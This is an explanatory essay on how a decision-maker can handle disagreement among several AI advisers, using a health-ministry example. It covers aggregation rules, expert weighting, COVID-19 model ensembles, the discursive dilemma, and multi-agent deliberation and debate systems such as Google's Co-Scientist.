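# When several AI advisers disagree: governing machine advice in science and policy

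## How several AI advisers come to give different answers

An AI adviser is an AI system whose answer, forecast or recommendation informs someone else's decision. A biologist choosing between experiments or an official drafting a regulation may consult one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) point out in *More Isn't Always Better* that most research on such advice has looked at people who consult a single system. People increasingly have access to several. AI advisers that are asked the same question form a panel, and its members can disagree.

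Suppose a health ministry will adopt a measure if its probability of working is at least 0.65. Officials ask five AI advisers to estimate that probability, and they answer 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the estimates are above the threshold, but the average of all five is 0.62, which is below it. The adviser that answered 0.2 may be badly wrong, or it may be the only one to have taken account of something important. The minister can't tell which from the number alone.

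A good deal depends on why the five numbers differ.

### What produces an answer

Most of the AI advisers discussed here are language models or have one at their core. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word, or part of a word, is. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on a very large body of text, so that its predictions come to match how such text usually continues. The content of that text and the date developers stopped collecting it limit what the model can get right without help.

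A model fresh from this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output. This later training can change the model's tone, how readily it gives a specific number, and how cautious it is about anything medical. The company that runs the product then usually places instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types, and an organisation that buys the product may add its own.

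Many products also let the model search the web or read documents that the user attaches, and the model then bases its answer partly on that text. The chat tool for Australian public servants will have access to a list of trusted websites, including government domains, according to GovAI, the government service behind it. A model that uses such a list may well produce a different briefing from one that searches the open web.

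An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes a step, such as a search query or a piece of code. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. An agent working on the ministry's question might look for trials, read several and reanalyse their data. If two agents open different papers at the start, they can arrive at different final numbers.

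All these layers shape each answer, so an outsider can rarely tell which of them caused a given difference. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) found consistent differences in how vendors' models read policy texts. They could not establish whether training data, tuning, product design, system prompts or chance caused these differences, but suspected a mixture.

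### Five sources of disagreement

The kind of disagreement matters more to a decision-maker than its technical cause, because different kinds need different remedies.

Some of the disagreement is chance. The software usually draws each piece of text at random from the model's probabilities, so the same model can answer the ministry with 0.6 in the morning and 0.7 in the afternoon, on opposite sides of the threshold, although nothing has changed. Developers allow for this when they measure their own products. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft post (gauravanand, 2026), reports that the company evaluated each of 100 research tasks in five independent runs and averaged the scores. The ministry can reduce this random variation with little effort by asking again and averaging the answers, but more evidence about the health measure would not remove it.

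Advisers may also have different information. Suppose a large foreign trial of the measure reported a poor result last month. The adviser at 0.2 found the report through a search tool, while the other four relied on older training data. Once an official gives the report to all five, the gap should shrink. Evidence is most effective at resolving this kind of disagreement. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to a range of models and compared the answers with official sources, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. One model wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Anyone who received both that answer and a correct one could check the official page to see which was right.

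Two advisers with the same information can still reach different answers because they use different methods, neither of them foolish. One might start from how often similar measures have worked elsewhere and estimate a 0.7 probability of success. Another might break the measure into four steps that must all succeed, give each a two-in-three chance, and multiply to get about 0.2.

Advisers with equal track records can also disagree. The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about a case. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The researchers grew the trees from 500 training cases, randomly sampling cases and features, and kept 30 to 36 trees that each got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. The trees still gave different predictions on individual cases. Two trees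 with 15 errors each will disagree on 30 of the 50 cases if they never err on the same one. The experiment doesn't isolate differences in method, because the sampling also gave the trees somewhat different data. Evidence can reduce disagreement over method, but slowly, because showing that one method is better takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes, and in this experiment the overall records were identical.

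Turning a probability into a recommendation requires a value judgement. Let *B* be the benefit if the measure works, *C* the harm if it fails, and *p* the probability that it works. Adopting the measure does at least as much good as harm on average when *p* × *B* is at least (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is at least *C* / (*B* + *C*). The ministry's threshold of 0.65 implies that *C* is about 1.86 times *B*, so it regards a failure as nearly twice as bad as a success is good. An adviser that weighted the two equally would set the threshold at 0.5 and recommend adoption on an estimate of 0.6. Two advisers can therefore agree on every fact and still give opposite recommendations, and no trial will resolve their disagreement. Asking only for a probability keeps out most of these value judgements, but perhaps not all of them if tuning has made one model more cautious than another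 about anything that could harm patients.

Lastly, the advisers may have answered different questions. One might count a health measure as working if hospital admissions fall at all, and another only if they fall by a tenth within a year. The first could then give it a 0.9 probability of working and the second 0.2, and both could be right.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change an AI adviser's answer in ways that are hard to foresee. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, describes tests of the sort of prompts that officials might write. One prompt asked for replies to two emails about AI regulation, with each reply saying which position the evidence better supported. The reply to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, favoured strong regulation, while the reply to the office of Friedrich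 Merz, of the centre-right CDU, favoured caution about sweeping regulation. Both claimed medium confidence. But the emails also expressed different worries, and the prompt asked for maximum helpfulness to each recipient, so the change of name alone may not have caused the reversal.

In a cleaner test, AlgorithmWatch asked for a rating, from 0 to 1, of the strength of an argument for nuclear power, and changed only the source named in the prompt. The rating was 0.78 when the source was an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which the answer described as an opponent of nuclear power. The lower rating rested largely on how unlikely the Foundation was to take such a position, which is a separate question from whether the argument is sound. (Many people would instead give an argument more credit when it comes from a usual opponent.)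 These tests were small, and similar changes elsewhere had no such effect, but a shift of that size would move an estimate of 0.7 well below the ministry's threshold. The remedy is to ask a more exact question, since further evidence about the measure would not clear up the confusion.

The ministry can narrow down the cause of the disagreement before it debates which answer is right. Officials can run each adviser several times to see how much of the spread is chance. They can specify what "work" means and by when, give all five advisers the same documents, and ask for the probability separately from the recommendation. If one adviser still answers 0.2, the most likely explanation is that it used a different method, and the officials can ask to see its calculation.

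### Science and policy

How much a disagreement matters depends on what happens if the decision-maker picks the wrong answer. In laboratory science, an adviser often supplies a hypothesis that the scientist can test. If it fails, she has lost some weeks and materials, and she can try the next one. Five conflicting hypotheses may even be welcome if the laboratory has time to test them all, since only one needs to succeed.

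A ministry that adopts a national measure is usually in a worse position. It never sees what would have happened without the measure, and it may have no second attempt, because the money has gone or the law is hard to reverse. One outcome is also weak evidence about the advice. An adviser that gave a 0.7 probability of success allowed for failure three times in ten, so one failure does not refute it. Policy questions also mix facts with values more thoroughly. Whether a measure lowers infections is a factual question, but whether the reduction justifies the cost or the intrusion is a value judgment, and the people who bear either can fairly ask who made it.

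The difference is one of degree. Ministries can try a measure in a few regions first, or phase it in, which makes the choice more like an experiment. Some research, such as a costly field study of a rare event, allows only one attempt.

### What is in use in 2026

Few current systems assemble a panel of models for the user. Council does this within Researcher, the research tool in Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. It runs an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model on the same question at the same time, and each writes a complete report. A third model, acting as judge, then summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. Microsoft announced Council in March 2026 and, according to its help page, offers it only through an early-access programme whose features may still change. In a companion feature, Critique, one model drafts a report and another checks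 and improves it, so the user receives a single document and may never learn that the models differed. Tsuchiya and Baba mention a non-Microsoft example, TeamAI, a commercial workspace that sends one prompt to several models and displays the answers side by side.

Governments have mostly bought access to several vendors. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, launched the USAi platform in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025). Staff can test several models on one prompt, which USAi presents as a way to find the best model for a given use. Agencies can also buy individual products, mostly through resellers. GSA's *Buy SI* lists offers on tools from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI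 (GSA now calls AI "SI", for super intelligence).

The Defense Department's GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that it had more than 1.7 million users by then. The European Commission runs GPT@EC, where users choose among several models, including some from OpenAI and Mistral. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lets its staff use GPT@EC for advisory and policy work. EDPS (2026) requires staff to review its output and states that the service does not replace human judgement.

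Other platforms are at an earlier stage. GovAI scheduled a first trial of its multi-model chat tool for April 2026 and a second for July. When TechRadar published *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop*, the European Parliament had only demonstrated its multi-vendor hub to members and staff.

The reasons these bodies give for using several vendors mostly concern dependence on a single supplier and have little to do with comparing advice. The Defense Department spoke of eliminating "vendor lock", and the Australian Government's *Tools*, a plan for the public service, gives the same aim. The US Energy Department offers staff Claude and Gemini and was adding OpenAI's models. FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity* reports that the department widened its choice after a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic exposed the danger of relying on one supplier.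 On most of these platforms, an official who wants a panel has to put the question to each model in turn.

It is hard to find out how many officials do this. A request under British freedom of information law produced just seven ChatGPT prompts by the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and the government refused broader requests as vexatious. Germany's digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role, though he had told a newspaper that he often uses them for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

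The prominent AI systems in science consist of many agents. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist has separate agents that propose hypotheses, review them, rank them through simulated debates and refine them, while a supervisor agent plans the work. *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced the system's publication in *Nature* and its gradual release to individual researchers, through a tool that Google's *Gemini for Science* describes as a prototype. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses laboratory data and proposes follow-up experiments. Clinical Laboratory International reports that *Nature* published Robin on the same day as Co-Scientist. Co-Scientist's agents all use Google's Gemini model, so when they disagree, the cause is likely to be their different tasks and instructions, or chance, and much less likely to be different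 training.

### Four views on what to do next

There are four broad views on how the minister should treat her five numbers. Some people would have her apply an aggregation rule, a procedure fixed in advance that turns several answers into one, and act on the result. Others would first have the advisers criticise one another's answers, or argue opposite sides before a judge, in the hope of exposing weak reasoning. Those who distrust any single figure would show her all five numbers, including the 0.2 and the reasons behind it, and leave the judgement to her. A fourth group would concentrate on an outside check, meaning evidence other than another adviser's opinion, such as a pilot of the measure in two or three regions.

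## The case for combining the answers by a fixed rule

Supporters of an aggregation rule value it mainly because it turns the five estimates into one number, so nobody at the ministry has to decide which adviser to believe. Without one, when the answers range from 0.2 to 0.9, an official who favours the measure can cite the 0.9, an opponent can cite the 0.2, and both can truthfully say they consulted an AI adviser.

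Suppose the measure should not be adopted, but each of the five advisers has an independent 30% chance of recommending it anyway. The probability that at least one recommends it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so an official who can pick an adviser will usually find support. The probability that three or more recommend it is only about 16%.

A rule fixed beforehand is also predictable. Anyone who has the five answers can recompute the result, and a critic can't accuse the ministry of inventing a procedure to suit the outcome. But the ministry also has to fix the list of advisers and the wording of the question. If officials can change either after they see the first answers, they keep most of their freedom to choose the result.

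The statistical argument is that errors partly cancel. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus an error, and the errors are independent, average to zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*. The average of *n* estimates then has an error of typical size *s*/√*n*. With five advisers, that is about 45% of the error of one. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share.

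### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic version of this argument concerns votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently. Under those assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises as the (odd) number of members grows, and approaches 1.

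For five advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the sum has three parts:

- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With fifteen such advisers, this rises to 95%. The effect also works in reverse. If each adviser is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time.

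Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. It means that knowing one adviser was right doesn't change the probability that another was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring independence just because voters did not influence each other. People who vote in secret may still make the same errors because they read the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method. AI advisers that never see one another's answers can likewise make the same errors because they share training text.

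Suppose we change the example so that the published evidence is sound on 80% of questions, where each adviser is right 85% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right 10% of the time. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of five is now right only 78% of the time, and a panel of thousands would never get past 80%, because nearly all the advisers are wrong whenever the evidence misleads. For this sort of reason, the encyclopedia entry rejects Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group becomes infallible, but it defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. Researchers have to measure how often AI advisers err together.

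### Five rules applied to the ministry's panel

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) lists a majority vote, a judge and consensus as the usual ways for a group of language models to settle on an answer. When the answers are probabilities, the ministry has more options.

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. The median is the middle estimate when they are sorted. In a majority vote, each adviser counts as a yes if its estimate is at least 0.65 and as a no otherwise, so estimates of 0.66 and 0.99 count equally.

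Geometric pooling uses odds, which are the probability that the measure works divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five estimates correspond to odds of 9, 2.33, 2.33, 1.5 and 0.25. Their product is 18.4. The fifth root of that is 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of 1.79/2.79, or 0.64.

Extremizing moves the pooled estimate further from one half, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring pooled odds of 1.79 gives odds of 3.20, or a probability of 0.76.

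| Rule | Result | Against the 0.65 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.62 | Fails |
| Median | 0.70 | Passes |
| Majority vote | 3 to 2 in favour | Passes |
| Geometric pooling of odds | 0.64 | Fails |
| Pooled odds, squared | 0.76 | Passes |

Extremizing makes sense when the advisers have separate evidence, and the power expresses a belief about how much of it is separate. If all five advisers start from even odds and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence, the correct procedure is to multiply their odds together without taking any root, which gives odds of 18.4, or a probability of 0.95. If all five have instead read the same report, multiplying would count that report five times, and something close to the plain pooled odds makes more sense. In the ministry's case, any power above about 1.06 is enough to pass the measure, and I doubt that anyone could estimate the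 overlap that precisely.

The rules also differ in how they treat an outlier. If the lowest adviser had answered 0.01 instead of 0.2, the median would still be 0.70 and the mean would drop slightly, to 0.58, but pooling the odds would give only 0.49. Pooling odds gives near-certain answers a lot of weight, which is useful if the adviser has found a fatal flaw in the measure but a serious weakness if it has misread a table.

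Two ministries with the same advisers, answers and threshold could therefore make opposite decisions about a measure because they used different rules to combine the answers. This makes the choice of rule a policy choice. An official who chooses the rule after seeing the five numbers is also choosing the answer, but less visibly. The ministry should choose the rule beforehand, preferably by testing the candidates on old questions whose outcomes it knows.

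### Giving better advisers more weight

All these rules treat the advisers as equals. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, which he called the classical model. It uses a test to set each expert's weight.

As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts assess both the quantity the client wants to know and a set of calibration questions from their own field, for which true values exist. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a middle value and a range, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two scores based on these answers. The calibration score measures how well the stated probabilities match what happened. On 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside an expert's ranges, so eight would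 be a bad sign. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. Analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually giving zero to experts whose calibration is very poor, and then take the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

The method has a long record. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 expert panels that worked under contract for clients with real problems. Colson and Cooke examined 33 later studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. That comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which biases it in the method's favor. When they set the weights on some questions and tested them on others, the advantage of performance weighting was smaller.

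AI advisers suit this approach in one respect, because a language model can answer hundreds of calibration questions in an afternoon. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding, and human experts have little patience for long tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a trial of Cooke-style weights on panels of language models. Using one weight per model across all subjects was already highly competitive. Cooke's weights did better when a model was reliable in one subject and unreliable in another, because they could reduce its influence only in the subjects where it was unreliable. They did not need many calibration questions, although more questions made the weights steadier.

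Two things could spoil the test. A model may have seen the calibration questions and their answers in training, so its score would partly measure memory. And when a developer replaces the model behind a product, the product's weight is still based on the old model's score.

Weights can matter as much as the choice of formula. If the adviser that answered 0.2 gets no weight because it did badly on the calibration questions, the mean of the other four is 0.725 and the measure passes. If it did well enough to count double, the mean is 0.55.

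### How governments have combined epidemic models

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used rules to combine conflicting model outputs every week. The models were epidemiological simulations and statistical forecasts made by separate research teams. This evidence therefore applies to AI advisers only by analogy, but it comes from real decisions.

In Britain the best-known number was R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. SPI-M-O, the modelling committee that advised the government's emergency science group, SAGE, estimated R for the UK, its four nations and the English health regions in papers such as *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 6 January 2021* (2021).

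Manley, Park and colleagues, in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, describe the weekly routine from early 2021, when SPI-M-O worked with the UK Health Security Agency. Each modelling team submitted an estimate of R with a range. Analysts combined the estimates using a method from Maishman and five co-authors (2021), a random-effects meta-analysis, which is a standard way of pooling studies that allows for real differences between them. The modellers then met to discuss the combined figure alongside their separate results, and excluded a model only if it had a clear error or its behaviour made no epidemiological sense. A review group gave final approval and published the figure.

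With equal weights, the combined estimate from *k* models is simply the mean. Its variance, which determines the width of the published range, is

(1/*k*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ² + *τ*²)

where *s*ᵢ is the uncertainty that model *i* reports about its own estimate and *τ*² is the variance between the models. The more the models disagree, the wider the range. Applied to the ministry's five numbers, with the advisers' own uncertainty set to zero for want of better information, the formula gives a 90% range of roughly 0.43 to 0.81. The threshold of 0.65 is well inside it. A ministry that followed the British practice of reporting ranges would learn that its panel had not settled the matter.

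Veronica Bowman, whose team at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built the system, explains the choice of equal weights in *The Good of the Many*, published by the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. The team wanted a method that people could understand and that was already established, because there was no time to peer-review a new one. It rejected the usual practice of giving more weight to estimates with narrow ranges. Many of the models' ranges reflected the precision of the calculation and took little account of doubtful data and assumptions, so the usual weights would have made the combined figure seem far too certain. In simulations, the equal-weight method coped with bias in up to a third of the models. Bowman adds that the combination will be biased if all its inputs are, and that nobody knows whether the method is the best available.

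Its accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe the true R. Manley and colleagues compared the published figure with the rate at which recorded cases were rising or falling. After allowing for a delay of one to three days, they found rank correlations of 0.82 in the Delta wave and 0.84 in the Omicron wave. (A value of 1 would mean that the two had exactly the same rank order.) This is only modest evidence of accuracy, since many of the models had been fitted to case data. The figure was fairly stable under other weightings. For mid-September 2021, equal weights gave a range of 0.91 to 1.07, and giving each type of data the same total weight gave 0.86 to 1.04.

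But the models behind those September figures disagreed. Models fitted to case data put R between 0.98 and 1.15, which suggested the epidemic was growing, while those fitted to hospital data put it between 0.80 and 0.93, which meant it was shrinking. The combined range included 1. An official who saw only that range would have no reason to ask why the hospital data gave a different result. Sherratt (2024) found that combining estimates of R in this way may make outbreaks harder to detect, because it averages over differences that matter.

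The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub allows a harder test, because its forecasts could be checked against later counts. The Hub, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, collected forecasts from dozens of teams. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The Hub at first took the mean of all the teams' forecasts at each quantile, then switched to the median in July 2020.

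Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models, including the combined one, on forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The score penalises wide ranges as well as outcomes that fall outside them. By this measure, the combined forecast had 39% less error than a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at last week's level. The best individual model had 37% less, but officials in 2020 could not have known which model that would be. The combined forecast ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its predictions. As one might expect of a median, it was also the single best forecast less often than any other model.

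The median forecast did worst when officials most needed it. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and when all the forecasts are too low, their median is too low as well. Case forecasts were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, report that while three waves were growing, ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

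The CDC has examined whether giving better teams more weight would improve its influenza forecast, which is still the unweighted median. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) recalculated three seasons of hospital forecasts with weights based on each team's performance over the previous two, four or six weeks. At least one weighted version beat the unweighted median every season, but it was not always the same one. At national level, the median with six-week weights had 3% and 9% less error than the unweighted median in the first two seasons, and 8% more in the third. Weighted means in the first season had 2.3 to 3.6 times the error of the unweighted median. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the unweighted median until one weighted version proves consistently better.

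I find this fairly strong evidence for simple rules when the same question comes up every week and nobody knows beforehand which model will do best. It is weaker evidence for using a simple rule on a single national measure, because the ministry gets no regular results that could show the rule is working badly.

### When a decision rests on several judgments

So far the rule has had to produce only one number. Policies usually depend on several linked judgments, and combining the advisers' answers on each can produce a contradiction. Suppose the ministry will adopt the measure if and only if it works and is affordable, and three advisers answer as follows.

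| | It works | It is affordable | Adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser B | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each adviser is consistent, a majority accepts that the measure works, a majority accepts that it is affordable, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from those two claims. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

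No cleverer way of counting votes removes it. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, for linked propositions like these, no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of answers, provided that each adviser is consistent and takes a position on everything.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which adviser gave which set of answers.
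- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the advisers' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's answers are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

The table is enough to prove this for three advisers. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, and the same number must be enough for every proposition. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts "it works", "it is affordable" and "do not adopt it", each of which has two, and so contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group rejects "it works" and, since it must take a position, accepts "it does not work", which has one supporter. One supporter is therefore enough, so the group must also accept "adopt it", which has one, and this contradicts its view that the measure does not work.

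The ministry has to give up one of the conditions, and systematicity is the usual choice. If the advisers vote only on the two premises and the ministry draws the conclusion itself, it adopts the measure and can publish its reasons. If they vote only on the conclusion, the ministry rejects the measure and has no reason to offer that a majority supports. Both procedures are defensible, and again the ministry should commit to one before it sees the answers.

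Averaging the advisers' probabilities partly avoids this problem. If each adviser's probabilities are consistent with one another, the mean probabilities are too, and the ministry can use them to calculate an expected benefit without first judging each premise true or false.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Tillmann argues from this that if the answers of AI systems count as preferences, there is no optimal way to combine them. That seems too pessimistic for factual questions, where a ministry can ask which rule is right most often. The argument applies better to disagreements over what the ministry should want.

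### The adviser that is right alone

Critics of fixed rules worry most about the adviser that answered 0.2. If it alone has noticed that the measure failed in a large foreign trial, every rule in the table gives too high a number, because the rules use only the estimates and not the reasons behind them. The median would not change even if the adviser lowered its estimate to zero.

Some rules use more than the final answers. Majority voting is the standard way to combine repeated answers from one language model. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) tried to improve on it. They had a small model answer each of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions 128 times and divided the answers into 16 groups of eight. The more a group's answers agreed, the more of its vote it kept, and the rest went to groups with similar written reasoning. A minority that agreed internally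 could therefore defeat a scattered majority. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. On the harder questions, the new rule was right and the majority wrong 366 times, and the reverse happened 185 times.

The gain is real but small, and it could not have been much larger, because at least one group chose the correct answer on only 44.7% of the questions. Even a perfect method of finding the right minority would have added only four percentage points. A panel of different models might well contain more correct minorities than repeated answers from one small model. Whether such a minority can persuade the others in discussion is a separate question.

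A defender of rules can also point out that if advisers are usually right, most lone dissenters are wrong. An official who feels free to side with the dissenter will do so more often when the dissenter's answer is convenient. A sensible compromise is to write the exception into the rule. The ministry could require officials, before they combine the estimates, to read the reasons and check the evidence of any adviser whose estimate is more than 0.3 from the median. The lowest estimate, 0.2, would trigger the check because the median is 0.70. The British routine included a similar check, in which the modellers explained their separate results before the review group approved the combined figure.

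### Whether values can be averaged

The other major objection is that some disagreements have no correct answer, so there are no errors to cancel out. Condorcet's theorem applies only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "correctness-apt" and notes that whether values and preferences qualify is controversial. If one adviser treats a failed measure as twice as bad as a success is good, and another treats them as equal, the average ratio is 1.5. That may be an acceptable compromise between two people who both have a right to a say, but AI advisers don't represent voters or patients whose interests it would serve. As an estimate, the average is meaningless unless there is a true ratio.

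The usual reply is to keep values out of the rule. The advisers supply probabilities, the rule combines them, and the minister sets the threshold and defends it in public. If the ministry asked for recommendations instead, and the adviser that answered 0.6 weighted benefit and harm equally, the vote would go from 3–2 to 4–1. The larger majority would look like stronger evidence that the measure works, although no adviser had changed its probability.

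## The case for having AI advisers argue it out

An aggregation rule leaves out the advisers' reasons, so if the adviser that answered 0.2 has found a report of a failed foreign trial, the other four never learn of it. Supporters of argument want the advisers to read and criticise one another's reasons before the ministry acts on any answer.

Having AI advisers argue it out can mean either of two procedures. In machine deliberation, the advisers read one another's answers and revise their own, usually until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. In debate before a judge, two AI systems argue for opposite answers throughout, and a person or another AI system decides between them. Researchers often call both procedures "debate", but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes them. Deliberation works only if the advisers can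 recognise a good argument, whereas in a debate the judge has to do this, and each system wins by finding faults in the other's case.

### Deliberation step by step

Each adviser first answers alone and gives its reasons. An adviser that has already read another's estimate of 0.9 may move towards it, which would leave the ministry with one fewer independent estimate. Answering alone also leaves a record of every adviser's position before the discussion.

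Software then passes the answers round. The designers decide whether each adviser reads all the others' answers, only some of them, or a summary by a separate model. According to Tillmann's review, some designers also assign roles, such as critic, or tell the advisers to hold divergent views. In the revision step, each adviser receives the others' reasons, its own earlier answer and an instruction to correct any error it finds. The exchange and revision can repeat. Nearly all the systems in the review stop after a fixed number of rounds, and in one an adviser leaves as soon as it has given the same answer twice.

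The ministry still has to choose a rule, such as a vote, for combining the advisers' final answers into a single result. This choice matters less if the answers have moved close together.

On the ministry's question, the adviser at 0.2 might describe the foreign trial, and the others might find the report sound. The revised answers could then be 0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.43, and the measure clearly fails. Or the lone adviser might give way to the four higher estimates. The answers could then be 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.71, and the measure passes. The advisers end up close together in both cases, so an official who sees only the final answers can't tell whether evidence or conformity produced the agreement. She also needs the first answers and each adviser's reason for changing its estimate. Experiments on language models are needed to find out how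 often each outcome occurs.

Human experts have used a similar procedure since the 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method. A coordinator sends the experts a questionnaire, which they answer separately. The coordinator then returns a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and asks anyone outside that range to explain why. The experts read these explanations without learning who wrote them, and can then revise their own answers. After two or more rounds, the group's estimate is usually the median of the final answers.

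Delphi keeps the experts anonymous so that a professor's rank doesn't decide the outcome. AI advisers have no rank, but a model may still give more weight to an answer labelled with a famous product's name. The ministry should probably remove the names, because AlgorithmWatch saw the rating of an argument change with its stated source. In Delphi, a coordinator also filters what the experts read, whereas AI advisers often read one another's full answers, including any persuasive but false passages. A clear advantage of software is that the ministry can rerun the whole discussion without one of the advisers, or with the answers in a different order, to see whether the result holds. A Delphi coordinator can't do this, because the experts remember the first discussion.

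### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Google's Co-Scientist uses debate to decide which research ideas are worth testing in a laboratory. A scientist sets a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The system then compares its agents' hypotheses in pairs, and a model picks the better hypothesis after each simulated debate.

The results feed into Elo ratings, a method that Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. A hypothesis with rating *R*₁ has an expected score against one with rating *R*₂ of

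*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

After each contest, a hypothesis's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is its expected score, and *K* sets the size of the steps. With a *K* of 32 and two hypotheses rated 1,400 and 1,200, the favourite's expected score is 0.76, so it gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses. An underrated idea can rise quickly after a few upsets, and the system can rank the hypotheses without comparing every pair, which would take 4,950 contests for 100 hypotheses. Agents rework the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

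Unlike in chess, where the rules determine the winner, a model judges which idea wins. If that model favours familiar mechanisms or confident prose, ideas with those qualities will get higher ratings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, accordingly treats tournaments as a way to improve ideas before any external check.

The laboratory evidence is favourable but narrow. Scientists chose among the leukaemia drugs that the system proposed, and tests on cells supported some of their choices. The system also proposed three new targets for treating liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. When researchers asked it why certain mobile pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, occur in many species of bacteria, it proposed the same explanation that a research team had reached independently.

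*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin in May 2026. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) observed that both groups presented only biological data and largely straightforward hypotheses, of the kind "this drug will work for that". *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake an experiment-ready idea for a broader discovery. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may not help patients. Scientists also made their own selection from the tournament's output, so it is unclear how much the tournament contributed. A stricter test would also test some low-ranked hypotheses in the laboratory.

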